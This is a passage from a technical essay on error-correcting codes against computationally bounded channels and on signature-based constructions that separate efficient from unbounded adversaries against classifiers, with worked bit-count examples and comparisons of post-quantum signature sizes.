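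The sender has to encode the message and signature together. If a short signature were sent in its own block, the channel could concentrate all its allowed errors there. Micali and colleagues report that separate encoding brings no improvement. Joint encoding adds little overhead. They allow $\sqrt{k}$ symbols each for the signature and the counter, so when $k$ is 10,000, 98 percent of the encoded symbols still carry the message.

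The security proof turns any channel that causes a decoding error into a signature forger. The forger runs the channel, obtains signatures for the messages the channel requests, encodes them, and list-decodes what the channel returns. If the receiver would have decoded wrongly, the list must contain a validly signed message-counter pair that has either a higher counter than the current one, or the current counter with a different message. The sender never signed such a pair, so the forger has broken the signature scheme. The coding scheme only needs one-way functions to exist, because they are enough to build secure signatures. The channel may even have more computing power than the receiver, as long as it cannot forge signatures.

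### How many more errors the receiver can correct

For binary codes, the scheme works at any error rate up to $1/2 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ can be any positive constant. This can be nearly twice the classical limit of one quarter. No scheme can reach one half, because a channel that flips half the bits at random erases all information. The tradeoff is a low rate. The best list-decodable code that Micali and colleagues cite has a rate on the order of $\gamma^4$. At an error rate of 40 percent, that is one message bit per 10,000 transmitted, up to a constant factor.

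For large alphabets, the 2005 paper corrects an error rate of $1 - \sqrt{R}$ using the list-decoding algorithm for Reed–Solomon codes, and any better list-decodable code would improve this rate. The journal version, *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise* (2010), raises it to $1 - R$. This is the best possible rate because an efficient channel can insert random errors, and no code can correct a higher rate of those.

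| Rate $R$ | Unbounded channel, $(1-R)/2$ | Efficient channel, 2005 version, $1-\sqrt{R}$ | Efficient channel, 2010 version, $1-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 46.9% | 75% | 93.8% |
| 1/4 | 37.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 1/2 | 25% | 29.3% | 50% |
| 0.81 | 9.5% | 10% | 19% |

At $R = 1/4$, a codeword of 1,000 symbols carries 250 symbols of information. A classical code can correct about 375 wrong symbols, the 2005 scheme about 500 and the 2010 scheme about 750. At high rates, the 2005 scheme corrects only slightly more errors than a classical code, while the 2010 scheme corrects twice as many at every rate.

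### What the sender must keep secret and remember

The scheme relies on a secret signing key, a counter and a limit on the channel's computing power. Micali and colleagues prove that all three are necessary for error rates above one quarter in binary codes, or above one half in general. They do this by giving an attack for each case in which one of the three is missing.

If the scheme uses no counter or other memory, the channel can let one codeword through and keep a copy. When the next codeword arrives, the channel replaces it with a word halfway between the two. The receiver then has two validly signed candidates and cannot tell which is new.

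If there is no secret key, the channel can run the encoder itself on another message and send a word halfway between the result and the real codeword. A channel with unlimited computing power can search all words within its error limit for one that the receiver decodes wrongly. The Plotkin bound guarantees that this search will succeed if the receiver has no secrets or memory of its own.

The counter causes practical difficulties. Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev, in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*, note that the guarantee fails if an adversary can alter a codeword after seeing a later one. This can easily happen to stored files. A sender who runs several servers must also keep one counter consistent across all of them.

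### Codes with less setup

*Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2018; first presented in 2010) removed the keys and the counter. The sender picks a new permutation and mask for each message, as in Lipton's scheme, and hides their description inside the codeword, where the receiver can find it but the channel cannot recognise it. This gives rates close to the Shannon capacity, but the designer must fix a polynomial limit on the channel's circuit size in advance, and the receiver obtains a short list of messages instead of one. Guruswami and Smith show that the list is unavoidable above an error rate of one quarter, even against channels that treat each bit separately. Adding the signatures of Micali and colleagues restores unique decoding.

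For channels with very little memory, the same approach needs no unproved assumption. Lipton's post *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010) explains that Noam Nisan's generator produces strings that provably look random to any computation whose memory is logarithmic in the input length. According to the comparison by Grossman and colleagues, Shaltiel and Silbak's 2016 codes need no shared setup but still return a list, and they rely on the assumption that pseudorandom generators against small circuits exist. Their 2020 codes decode uniquely against memory-limited channels without any assumption.

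*Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, by Silbak and Wichs, describes a serious weakness in schemes that fix the channel's computational limit in advance. The encoder and decoder take more computation than the channel is allowed. An adversary with equipment similar to the sender's and receiver's could therefore exceed the limit, and the guarantee does not cover that adversary. The same objection would apply to a classifier that is secure only against attackers too weak to run it.

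Grossman and colleagues allowed the channel any polynomial running time and replaced the secret key with a public random string known to the sender, receiver and channel. The sender and receiver keep no state between messages. Over large alphabets, their codes correct any error rate below both $1-R$ and one half. The drawback is that they had to assume a hash function with strong properties, which they could establish only for an idealised, perfectly random function.

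Their paper also defines pseudodistance. A code has high pseudodistance if no efficient algorithm can find two messages whose codewords are close, although such pairs may exist. This resembles a classifier whose adversarial examples are infeasible to find, but high pseudodistance does not guarantee that decoding works. For example, if a code uses a scrambled permutation to map each $n$-bit message to an $n$-bit codeword, then every $n$-bit string is a codeword. A channel that flips one bit therefore produces the valid codeword of a different message, without having to identify that message. Similarly, an attacker on a classifier only needs an input that gets the wrong label and does not have to understand why it does.

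Silbak and Wichs achieved nearly the same error rates with standard assumptions and no setup. The sender picks a random seed $r$ and computes $h_r(m)$, a short hash of the message. It encodes the message with an efficient list-decodable code and protects the seed and hash with a separate, highly redundant code. Each transmitted symbol combines one symbol from each code, so the channel cannot concentrate its limited number of errors on the seed and hash. The receiver recovers the seed and hash, list-decodes the message, and outputs the candidate whose hash matches. To cause an error, the channel would have to find a second message with the same hash. If the sender draws a new seed for each message, one-way functions are enough to make this infeasible. A sender who uses one public seed for every message needs a collision-resistant hash function, for which it is infeasible to find any two inputs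 with the same output.

At a code rate of 0.6, this construction corrects error rates of just under 40 percent, compared with 20 percent classically. It cannot correct error rates above one half, because anyone can encode a message, so the channel could overwrite half of the codeword with half of another. At a code rate near 0.9, the decoder corrects error rates up to 10 percent, and at error rates up to nearly 90 percent it returns either the right message or a failure symbol. Silbak and Wichs also prove that any code of this type that beats the Singleton bound yields a one-way function, so the assumption is minimal.

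### Binary codes since 2025

Codes over large alphabets leave the binary case open. Silbak and Wichs (2025) address the binary case in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, using a public seed and assuming error rates below one quarter. When the error rate is close to one quarter, their code rate is about 0.037, compared with a classical rate of about zero and a Shannon capacity of 0.188. Their main construction relies on the standard assumption that learning with errors, a problem of solving noisy linear equations, is hard. It also requires the adversary to choose the message before seeing the seed. Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2025) remove this restriction in *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions*.

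These codes need randomness. Silbak and Wichs explain that limiting the channel's computing power does not help a fixed deterministic code, because a short program could already contain a message and an error pattern that defeat the code. In the game for classifiers, the challenger draws the input at random, so an attacker cannot rely on one bad case prepared in advance.

*Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2026) closed the remaining gap to the Shannon capacity for codes with keys. In the public-key version, the receiver holds the secret and anyone can encode, the reverse of the signature scheme. Unique decoding works when the error rate is below one quarter. The paper also describes a version in which everyone can inspect a program for encoding and decoding, but its security depends on an idealised form of obfuscation, which hides a secret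 key inside runnable code.

These results assume pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) studies such codes for watermarking AI-generated content. Assuming that they exist is less secure than assuming that one-way functions exist. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (2025) proves that even an ideal random hash function, used as a black box, is not enough to build codes that tolerate a constant rate of random errors.

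### From a code to a classifier

In the 2009 post, Lipton asked whether the idea of a reasonable channel could work outside information theory. One reader replied by pointing to a 2004 paper on spam filters and suggested that spammers, too, could be geniuses, dumb or reasonable.

A code becomes a classification task when part of the message serves as the label. Suppose the label $y$ is the first bit of a random message and the input $x$ is the message's codeword. The classifier decodes $x$ and outputs the first bit of the decoded message.

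| Error correction | Classification |
|---|---|
| Message | Label and everything else the input conveys |
| Codeword | Untouched input |
| Channel | Attacker |
| Permitted error rate | Perturbation budget, as a fraction of the input's length |
| Decoder | Classifier |
| Failure symbol | Refusal |
| Sender | Source of the data |

With the code of Silbak and Wichs at a rate of 0.6, an efficient attacker who can change up to 30 percent of the symbols has only a negligible chance of causing an error. An unbounded attacker can succeed much more often. For any fixed 40 percent of the positions, there are vastly more messages than ways to fill those positions, so almost every codeword $x$ agrees there with a huge number of others, many of which also have the same seed and hash. Such a codeword differs from $x$ in at most 60 percent of the positions, so the attacker can reach a word halfway between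 them from either one by changing at most 30 percent of the symbols. If the two messages have different labels, the classifier's answer for this word is wrong for one of them.

However, the labels need not differ. If the source repeats the label in every symbol, a majority vote recovers it whenever an attacker, even an unbounded one, changes fewer than half of the symbols. The classical limits arise because a code must distinguish many messages, whereas a two-class label has only two values. Computational hardness therefore helps a classifier only if the inputs do not already protect the label better than the rest of their content.

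The signature scheme does not carry over directly, because its counter depends on messages arriving in order. In the classifier game, the inputs are independent, and the attacker can draw more of them, each with a valid signature. The attacker can then choose one with the opposite label and move $x$ halfway towards it, which for binary inputs means changing about a quarter of the bits. The classifier cannot use a counter to identify which of the two is the current input. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by using a new key for every input. A classification task from 2022 reuses list decoding directly.

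A more basic difference is that the sender designs the codeword. Every construction above depends on the sender adding redundancy, and a signature or hash where the scheme uses one, before the channel acts. Someone who builds an image classifier controls only the decoder. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are redundant, but no theorem guarantees a minimum distance between photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, and nothing in the image serves as a signature. Two photographs of the same cat can also differ in nearly every pixel, so the classifier has no single original to recover. The coding results apply directly only where people design the inputs, as with barcodes and signed files.

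## Classifiers protected by digital signatures

Garg and colleagues designed the inputs, as a sender does in coding theory. Their construction starts from any classifier with known adversarial examples and attaches a digital signature to every input. The new classifier checks the signature, passes the input to the old classifier if it is valid, and rejects the input otherwise. An efficient attacker then can't exploit the old classifier's weakness, but an unbounded attacker still can.

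Let $Q$ be the original task, with inputs of $d$ bits, and let $h$ be a classifier for it. On untouched inputs, $h$ errs with probability $\alpha$. Its adversarial risk with a budget of $b$ bit flips is $\beta$, which is much larger than $\alpha$. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits might misclassify 2 percent of untouched images, while 90 percent of images have an adversarial example within 10 bit flips.

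### A first attempt with one key

In the simplest version, the data source generates a single pair of keys, a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a public verification key $\mathsf{vk}$. It draws an example $(x, y)$ from $Q$, signs $x$ to get a signature $\sigma$, and releases the pair $(x, \sigma)$ with the label $y$. The new classifier uses $\mathsf{vk}$ to check $\sigma$. It outputs $h(x)$ if $\sigma$ is a valid signature for $x$, and rejects the input if it is not.

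Changing only $\sigma$ gains an attacker nothing, because the classifier still outputs $h(x)$ or refuses. An attacker who changes the image to $x'$ must forge a valid signature for $x'$.

Garg and colleagues find two faults in this version. First, the learner needs $\mathsf{vk}$ as well as examples, whereas the standard definition of a learning problem gives it only examples. Allowing such extra information would make the problem trivial, because the source could simply give the learner a finished robust classifier. Second, only the holder of $\mathsf{sk}$ can generate new examples, but the security game gives the attacker a sampler, and a referee who tests a claim of robustness needs one too.

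If all examples are signed with the same key, the attacker can also replace the original with another validly signed example that has a different label, as in the coding schemes. If the two images differ in 150 pixels and their 512-bit signatures differ in 256 bits, the attacker can make the swap with 406 flips, without forging a signature.

### A fresh key for every example

Garg and colleagues repair the scheme by generating a new key pair for every example and including the verification key in the input. Anyone can now produce examples by running the key generator, and the learner needs no extra information. A signature copied from another example fails the check because it was made with a different key.

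However, the attacker can now generate its own pair of keys, sign an altered image with its own signing key, and overwrite the verification key in the input. Two unrelated 256-bit keys differ in about 128 bits, so this would be cheap. Garg and colleagues prevent it by storing the key in an error-correcting code. The source produces each example in five steps:

1. It draws $(x, y)$ from $Q$.
2. It generates a fresh pair $(\mathsf{sk}, \mathsf{vk})$.
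3. It signs $x$ with $\mathsf{sk}$, which gives a signature $\sigma$ of $\ell(n)$ bits.
4. It encodes $\mathsf{vk}$ as a codeword $[\mathsf{vk}]$ of $n$ bits, from which a decoder can recover $\mathsf{vk}$ after up to $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ flips. The constant $\mathsf{er}$ is the code's error tolerance.
5. It releases $(x, \sigma, [\mathsf{vk}])$ with the label $y$ and keeps $\mathsf{sk}$ out of the example.

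The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature:

$$h_n(x, \sigma, c) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature for } x \text{ under } \mathsf{Decode}(c) \\ \star & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The task $Q$ and the classifier $h$ stay fixed while $n$ grows. The security parameter is therefore the length of the key and its codeword, and does not depend on the image's resolution.

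The preprint calls this Construction 7. Its Theorem 8, which is Theorem 6 in the published version, makes two claims. For every polynomial $s$,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{\mathsf{er} \cdot n,\, s}(h_n) \le \alpha + \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

and for unbounded attackers,

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_{b + \ell(n)}(h_n) \ge \beta$$

For every budget from $b + \ell(n)$ up to $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$, the robustness gap is therefore at least $\beta - \alpha$ minus a negligible term. For the digit classifier above, that is 88 percentage points.

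This does not contradict the theorem of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, because the theorem requires independent coordinates and here the signature depends on the image and the key.

### Why an efficient attacker fails

The proof converts any successful attacker on the classifier into a forger of signatures. The forger receives a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$ without the matching signing key, and may ask for a signature on one message of its choice. It then proceeds as follows:

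1. It draws $(x, y)$ from $Q$ and asks for a signature $\sigma$ on $x$.
2. It encodes $\mathsf{vk}$ and gives the attacker the input $(x, \sigma, [\mathsf{vk}])$ and the label $y$. To the attacker, this is an ordinary round of the security game.
3. It answers the attacker's queries to $h_n$ by running $h_n$ itself, which takes no secret. If the attacker asks for more examples, the forger makes them with fresh keys.
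4. When the attacker hands in $(x', \sigma', c')$, the forger outputs $x'$ and $\sigma'$.

Suppose the attacker wins with at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ flips. Even if all of them fall on the encoded key, $c'$ still decodes to $\mathsf{vk}$. Since the classifier did not refuse, $\sigma'$ is a valid signature for $x'$ under $\mathsf{vk}$. If $x'$ differs from $x$, the forger has a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. If $x'$ equals $x$, the classifier's output is $h(x)$, so the attacker won only because $h$ mislabels the untouched image, which happens with probability $\alpha$. Therefore

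$$\Pr[\text{attacker wins}] \le \alpha + \Pr[\text{forgery}]$$

If $\alpha$ is 2 percent and an attacker wins 7 percent of rounds, the forger succeeds in at least 5 percent. Apart from running the attacker, the forger only has to supply the examples and the classifier's answers, so the reduction loses almost no security. The reduction requires that polynomial-size circuits can compute $h$ and sample from $Q$. Otherwise, Garg and colleagues have to assume that the signature scheme stays secure even against forgers who are given values of $h$ and samples from $Q$.

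The forger asks for only one signature, so a one-time signature scheme is enough. Such schemes are secure only if the signer uses each key once. *ML-DSA will have to do*, a 2026 survey of signature schemes by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, explains that two signatures on different messages under the same one-time key probably let anyone sign any message. This cannot happen in the construction because every example has its own key.

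### How an unbounded attacker succeeds

An unbounded attacker starts from $(x, \sigma, [\mathsf{vk}])$ and leaves the encoded key alone:

1. It searches the images within $b$ flips of $x$ for an $x'$ that $h$ labels wrongly. One exists with probability $\beta$.
2. It tries all $2^{\ell(n)}$ strings of the signature's length until one passes the check for $x'$ under $\mathsf{vk}$. At least one must pass, because the real signing key could have produced it.
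3. It submits $x'$ with this signature and the original encoded key.

The attacker flips at most $b$ bits of the image and $\ell(n)$ bits of the signature. The classifier accepts the signature and outputs $h(x')$, which is wrong. An efficient attacker can find $x'$ for many classifiers, but finding a valid signature for it requires unbounded computing power.

### A worked example

In one example, the images are black and white with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 bits, and the classifier fails after 10 pixels are flipped. The signature has 512 bits and the verification key has 256 bits, as in Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme.

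An unbounded attacker needs at most 10 + 512 = 522 flips. To leave room for a gap, the code must tolerate at least that many errors. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the encoded key must have at least 5,220 bits. A codeword of 5,230 bits tolerates 523 errors, one more than the required minimum. The input then has 784 + 512 + 5,230 = 6,526 bits, of which the image takes up 12 percent.

The figure of 522 flips is correct only if every bit of the signature has to change. If the new signature is unrelated to the old one, only about 256 of its bits will differ, so about 266 flips are enough. If the scheme allows many valid signatures per message, the attacker can choose one that is even closer to the old signature.

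The protection fails once the attacker can flip enough bits to replace the key. The attacker finds a misclassified image $x'$, generates its own key pair, signs $x'$, and flips bits of the encoded key until it decodes to the attacker's key. The codewords of two unrelated keys typically differ in about half their positions, here 2,615. The decoder corrects the last 523 differences, so 2,092 flips are enough. The image and signature need at most 522 more, which brings the total to about 2,600 flips, or 40 percent of the input. Generating keys, signing and encoding take a fraction of a second, so every attacker who can find a misclassified image succeeds with this many flips. If finding one is easy, the robustness gap disappears.

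The table shows what an attacker can do with each budget, assuming that $h$ correctly labels every image within nine flips of the original and that misclassified images at ten flips are easy to find.

| Flips allowed | Efficient attacker | Unbounded attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Fails | Fails |
| 10 to 521 | Fails | Succeeds if a valid signature for the altered image is close enough to the old one |
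| 522 or 523 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 524 to about 2,600 | The theorem gives no guarantee | Succeeds |
| More than about 2,600 | Typically succeeds by replacing the key | Succeeds |

A longer codeword widens the range in which the theorem guarantees a gap. With 10,460 bits, the range runs from 522 to 1,046 flips.

### The role of refusal

The construction works only if the classifier can refuse to answer. If it instead returned $h(x')$ whenever the signature check failed, an attacker could flip 10 pixels and ignore the signature. If it returned a fixed label such as "seven", an attacker could flip one bit of the signature and cause an error on any digit other than seven. For classifiers that must always answer, Garg and colleagues give a separate construction that uses signatures differently.

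The encoded key tolerates hundreds of flipped bits, but the image and signature tolerate none, so accidental corruption also leads to refusals. If a faulty cable flips each bit with a probability of 0.1 percent, the 1,296 bits of image and signature arrive intact only 27 percent of the time, and the classifier refuses nearly all the rest.

Letting a classifier refuse inputs helps little against unbounded attackers. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a classifier with refusals that is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into one without refusals that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The new classifier copies the old one's label if there is one. If the old one refuses, the new one searches within distance $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that the old one accepts, and copies that label. If an attacker has moved the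 input by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the original is within reach of the search, so the search always finds an accepted input. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, where the old classifier never gives a wrong label. Similarly, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is usually infeasible, but it needs no additional training data, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about classifiers that can refuse inputs are plausible. For 12 of 14 published defences, the reported results would imply that there is a classifier without refusals that is far more robust than any known.

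The theorem does not apply to the signature construction. It assumes that the old classifier gives no wrong label within $\varepsilon$ of the original input, but $h_n$ mislabels inputs with forged signatures. A search with unlimited computing power would find these inputs along with the original and could not distinguish them from it. Tramèr also notes that the reduction does not carry over to results based on computational hardness, and cites Garg and colleagues' paper as an example.

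### Why the signature must be short

An unbounded attacker may have to rewrite the whole signature, so the signature's length sets the smallest budget at which the theorem guarantees a gap. The code's error tolerance sets the largest. If the signature has more than $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ bits, the theorem does not guarantee a gap at any budget.

Garg and colleagues use signatures of polylogarithmic length, meaning at most a fixed power of $\log n$. An unbounded attacker then needs only $b$ plus a polylogarithmic number of flips, while an efficient attacker fails even when allowed a constant fraction of $n$ flips.

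To get such short signatures, the signer first hashes the image to a short string, so the signature's length does not depend on the size of the image. The signer then runs the scheme with a security parameter $\lambda$ much smaller than $n$, for example $\lambda = (\log_2 n)^2$. For $n = 2^{20}$, this gives $\lambda = 400$. If the best attack takes $2^\lambda = n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, its running time exceeds every polynomial in $n$. But an attack that takes only $2^{\sqrt{\lambda}} = n$ steps breaks the scheme. Ordinary one-way functions may allow such an attack, so Garg and colleagues assume exponentially hard one-way functions, which take exponential time to invert by any method.

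Ordinary one-way functions still give a gap, but it begins at a larger budget. Suppose the signature has $\lambda^2$ bits and the source stretches the encoded key to $n = \lambda^4$ bits. An unbounded attacker then needs at most $b + \sqrt{n}$ flips, while an efficient attacker still fails even with a budget of a constant fraction of $n$ flips. This differs from Construction 7 only in that the key takes up a shrinking share of its codeword as $\lambda$ grows. The stronger assumption only affects how small the unbounded attacker's budget can be.

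The choice of signature scheme matters much more at realistic sizes. A large quantum computer could forge Ed25519 signatures efficiently, and schemes designed to resist quantum attacks take up more space. The table applies the sizes that Cloudflare reports to the same 784-bit image, with 10 flips and an error tolerance of 10 percent.

| Scheme | Signature (bits) | Verification key (bits) | Flips that suffice for an unbounded attacker | Minimum length of encoded key (bits) |
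|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (not quantum-safe) | 512 | 256 | 522 | 5,220 |
| SQIsign I | 1,184 | 520 | 1,194 | 11,940 |
| FN-DSA-512 | 5,328 | 7,176 | 5,338 | 53,380 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 19,360 | 10,496 | 19,370 | 193,700 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 62,848 | 256 | 62,858 | 628,580 |
| UOV Is | 768 | 532,608 | 778 | More than 532,608 |

The main general-purpose standard is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024). With ML-DSA-44, the image would make up less than half a percent of the input. UOV has the shortest post-quantum signature in the table, but its verification key is very large, and every input in this construction must include that key.

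SQIsign fits best, but it and UOV are both still candidates, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Cloudflare thinks SQIsign is unlikely to be widely available before 2035. SLH-DSA relies only on the security of hash functions, so its assumption is the closest to the theorem's, but its signatures are the longest in the table.

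### Does the signature do all the work?

An obvious objection is that the construction does not improve the classifier. Without the signature and key, $h$ still fails after 10 flips. The proof uses only the error rate of $h$ and its efficiency, so a program that reports whether the top-left pixel is black would get the same protection, even though one flip defeats it. Forging a signature is hard for the attacker, but finding an adversarial example for $h$ may still be as easy as computing one gradient.

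The signature also protects only against changes made after signing. If someone puts a sticker on a stop sign before a camera photographs it and signs the image, the signature is valid and the input to $h$ includes the sticker.

For this example, an error-correcting code is a simpler and better practical defence than the signature construction. A source that can add thousands of bits to every input can use the same 6,526 bits to encode the image itself. Standard codes of this length can carry the image's 784 bits and efficiently correct 652 errors, or 10 percent. The classifier would then recover the exact original image after any 652 flips, whereas the signature scheme tolerates 523. This guarantee also holds against unbounded attackers and requires no refusals or unproved assumptions.

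Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their task is ad hoc, and reply that the theorem is an existence result and that before it there was no provable evidence that computational hardness could help robustness. This reply is sound. Efficient attackers succeed on product distributions and might have succeeded on all others too, and even one artificial counterexample is enough to rule that out.

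They also suggest that the result may matter for more natural tasks, because a long input can be altered in exponentially many ways and searching through them could be hard. This argument is much weaker, because a photograph can be altered in just as many ways, yet an attacker can use the gradient to find a successful alteration in a single step. In the signature scheme, the search is hard because having a valid signature doesn't help an attacker make another, and nobody has identified a comparable property in image classifiers.

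Finally, Garg and colleagues point out that some trained defences seem to resist known attacks, although certification methods prove much less robustness for them. They propose developing certificates that cover only efficient attackers, which might give better bounds for existing classifiers. The theorem shows that such a certificate could in principle guarantee more robustness than one that also covers unbounded attackers, but the proof doesn't show how to construct one without a signature in the input.

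## Which classifiers the separation covers

The theorem on signed inputs compares two attackers against one classifier. Another classifier for the same task might withstand even unbounded attackers, and a defender who had it would not need cryptography. The known results differ in which classifiers an unbounded attacker defeats: one particular classifier, every one that an efficient algorithm can learn, every one below a certain size, or all of them. In each case, some classifier withstands all efficient attackers if forging signatures is infeasible.

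### A single classifier

Garg and colleagues also wanted a gap for classifiers that must always answer. In their Construction 13, the signature no longer protects an image. Instead, the label records whether the signature is valid. The source produces each input in four steps:

1. It draws a string $x$ and a label $y$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. It generates a fresh pair of keys and encodes $x$ and the verification key as codewords of $n$ bits each. The code tolerates $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ flips.
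3. If $y = 1$, it signs $x$. If $y = 0$, it draws a random string of the same length $\ell(n)$ that is not a valid signature for $x$.
4. It releases the two codewords together with $n$ copies of the signature or random string.

The classifier decodes $x$ and the key, checks every copy, and always outputs a label, which is 1 if at least one copy is valid and 0 otherwise.

To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy, which takes at least $n$ flips and exceeds the budget of $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$. To turn a 0 into a 1, it has to make one copy valid, which requires forging a signature on a string that nobody signed. By Theorem 14, the computational risk is therefore negligible. An unbounded attacker can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one copy, using at most $\ell(n)$ flips. It succeeds on every input with label 0 and on none with label 1, so the adversarial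 risk is one half, which Garg and colleagues note is the same as for a coin toss.

The construction without refusals needs a much longer input. The sizes used earlier were a 512-bit signature and 5,230-bit codewords that tolerate 523 flips. With those sizes, the input contains 5,230 copies of the signature and is about 2.7 million bits long. The 523 flips are 0.02 percent of the input, compared with 8 percent in the construction with refusals.

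However, the unbounded attacker succeeds only because the classifier outputs 1 even if only one copy is valid. Suppose it instead outputs 1 only if more than half are valid. With $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ flips, an attacker can alter at most $\mathsf{er} \cdot n$ copies, and $\mathsf{er}$ is below one quarter for any binary code with a constant rate. Fewer than a quarter of the copies are then valid on an input with label 0, and more than three quarters on an input with label 1. Both codewords also decode correctly. This classifier therefore makes no errors within this budget, even against an unbounded attacker.

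A faster version takes the majority of the copies bit by bit and checks the resulting signature once. To change any bit of the result, an attacker must flip that bit in at least half of the copies, or 2,615 copies in the example. Both versions are efficient and never refuse, and neither depends on signatures being hard to forge.

Theorem 14 thus separates efficient from unbounded attackers for one classifier, but not for the task. Garg and colleagues write that their results of this kind apply to certain classifiers and do not rule out a robust classifier for the same problem. The theorem does show that a gap can exist without the classifier refusing any inputs, but a defender facing this task would count the valid copies instead.

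### Every classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn

A stronger result requires a task for which robust classifiers are hard to find. Degwekar and colleagues built such a task from a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which has a secret key $k$ and here outputs a single bit. An efficient algorithm without the key cannot distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses, even after seeing many of them. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do.

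The key stays the same for all examples. For each one, the source draws a random string $x$ and releases:

$$\text{label 0:}\ \big(0,\ \mathsf{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big) \qquad \text{label 1:}\ \big(1,\ \mathsf{Encode}(x, 1 - F_k(x))\big)$$

For example, suppose $x$ is 0110 and $F_k(x)$ is 1. An input with label 0 is then the bit 0 followed by the encoding of 01101, and an input with label 1 is the bit 1 followed by the encoding of 01100.

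A classifier that reads the first bit is always right on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can defeat it by flipping that bit. A classifier that contains $k$ can ignore the first bit, decode the rest, compute $F_k(x)$ and compare the result with what it decoded. This works even if an attacker changes an eighth of the codeword. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn one, because examples are not enough to predict $F_k$ on a new string. In the earlier task of Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, the known robust classifier was efficient only against a constant number of flips. Degwekar and colleagues remove this limit with the error-correcting code.

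The same construction works for other problems that are hard to learn. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version that encodes an input of the hard problem and attaches its label as one extra bit. Any efficient classifier that still classifies correctly after an attacker flips that bit would also solve the original problem.

In Corollary 9, Garg and colleagues combine a task of this type with their signature construction. The source signs the whole string, including the label bit, and attaches the encoded verification key. A classifier that checks the signature and then reads the label bit withstands efficient attackers, because changing that bit requires forging a signature. The classifier needs no training. An unbounded attacker can flip the label bit and forge a new signature, changing at most $1 + \ell(n)$ bits in total.

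Every other efficiently learned classifier fails as well. The reason is that anyone can generate keys and sign examples. A learner for the signed task can therefore be turned into one for the unsigned task:

1. Attach a fresh key and signature to every unsigned training example.
2. Run the learner for the signed task on the results.
3. Sign each new input before passing it to the learned classifier.

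If the classifier for the signed task were robust against unbounded attackers, this procedure would produce a robust classifier for the unsigned task, which no efficient algorithm can learn.

The two papers give different figures for how badly learned classifiers fail. Degwekar and colleagues prove that one efficient attacker reduces every learned classifier's accuracy to about one half. Garg and colleagues define a robust-hard problem as one where every efficient learner has an adversarial risk of at least 1 minus a negligible term, and they state Corollary 9 with this figure. The figure is too high for two equally likely labels, because a classifier that always outputs 0 is right half the time, whatever the attacker does.

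On the task above, both figures are correct for different classifiers. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate of a learned classifier on untouched inputs. Since an efficient algorithm cannot distinguish $F_k(x)$ from $1 - F_k(x)$ on a new string, the classifier treats an input with a flipped first bit like an untouched input that starts with that bit. Whenever it would be right about the untouched input, it is wrong about the flipped one. Its error rate after the flip is therefore $1 - \alpha$, up to a negligible term, and

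$$\mathrm{AdvRisk} \;\ge\; \max(\alpha,\, 1 - \alpha) - \mathrm{negl}(n) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

A classifier that errs on 1 percent of untouched inputs fails on about 99 percent of flipped ones. The lower bound of one half holds for all efficient learners, and the figure near 1 applies to those whose classifiers are accurate.

Corollary 9 limits the learner, but not the attacker, to efficient computation. With unlimited computing power and enough examples, a learner could try every key until one fits the data, and the resulting classifier would withstand the unbounded attacker. The result therefore relies on computational hardness both to stop the learner from finding $k$ and to stop the efficient attacker from forging signatures.

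Degwekar and colleagues also describe a task for which no efficient robust classifier exists. They replace $F_k$ with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing, so no short key would help. Signing this task's inputs would extend the corollary from learned classifiers to all efficient ones. One obstacle is that the signature proof as it stands requires an efficient source, which cannot compute such a function either. However, Degwekar and colleagues point out that the source only has to produce random strings together with their function values. It can do this with a one-way permutation, a one-way function that permutes the strings of each length, by choosing the preimage first.

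### Every classifier below a certain size

In *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) limit the classifier's memory but not its computing power. They count the bits that a learner outputs after seeing the data as parameters, but not the fixed program that uses these bits. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they construct a task for which a classifier with no parameters withstands efficient attackers. On the same task, a classifier with $\alpha/2$ parameters cannot reach an error below one third against unbounded attackers. The task's designer can set $\alpha$ to any polynomial in the security parameter.

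The source hides the label $b$, a random bit, in two places. One is a signature on $b$, and the other is a masked copy of $b$. The mask comes from a secret string $P$ of $\alpha$ bits, which is the same for all inputs, and a random string $u$, which is new for each input. In simplified form, an input is

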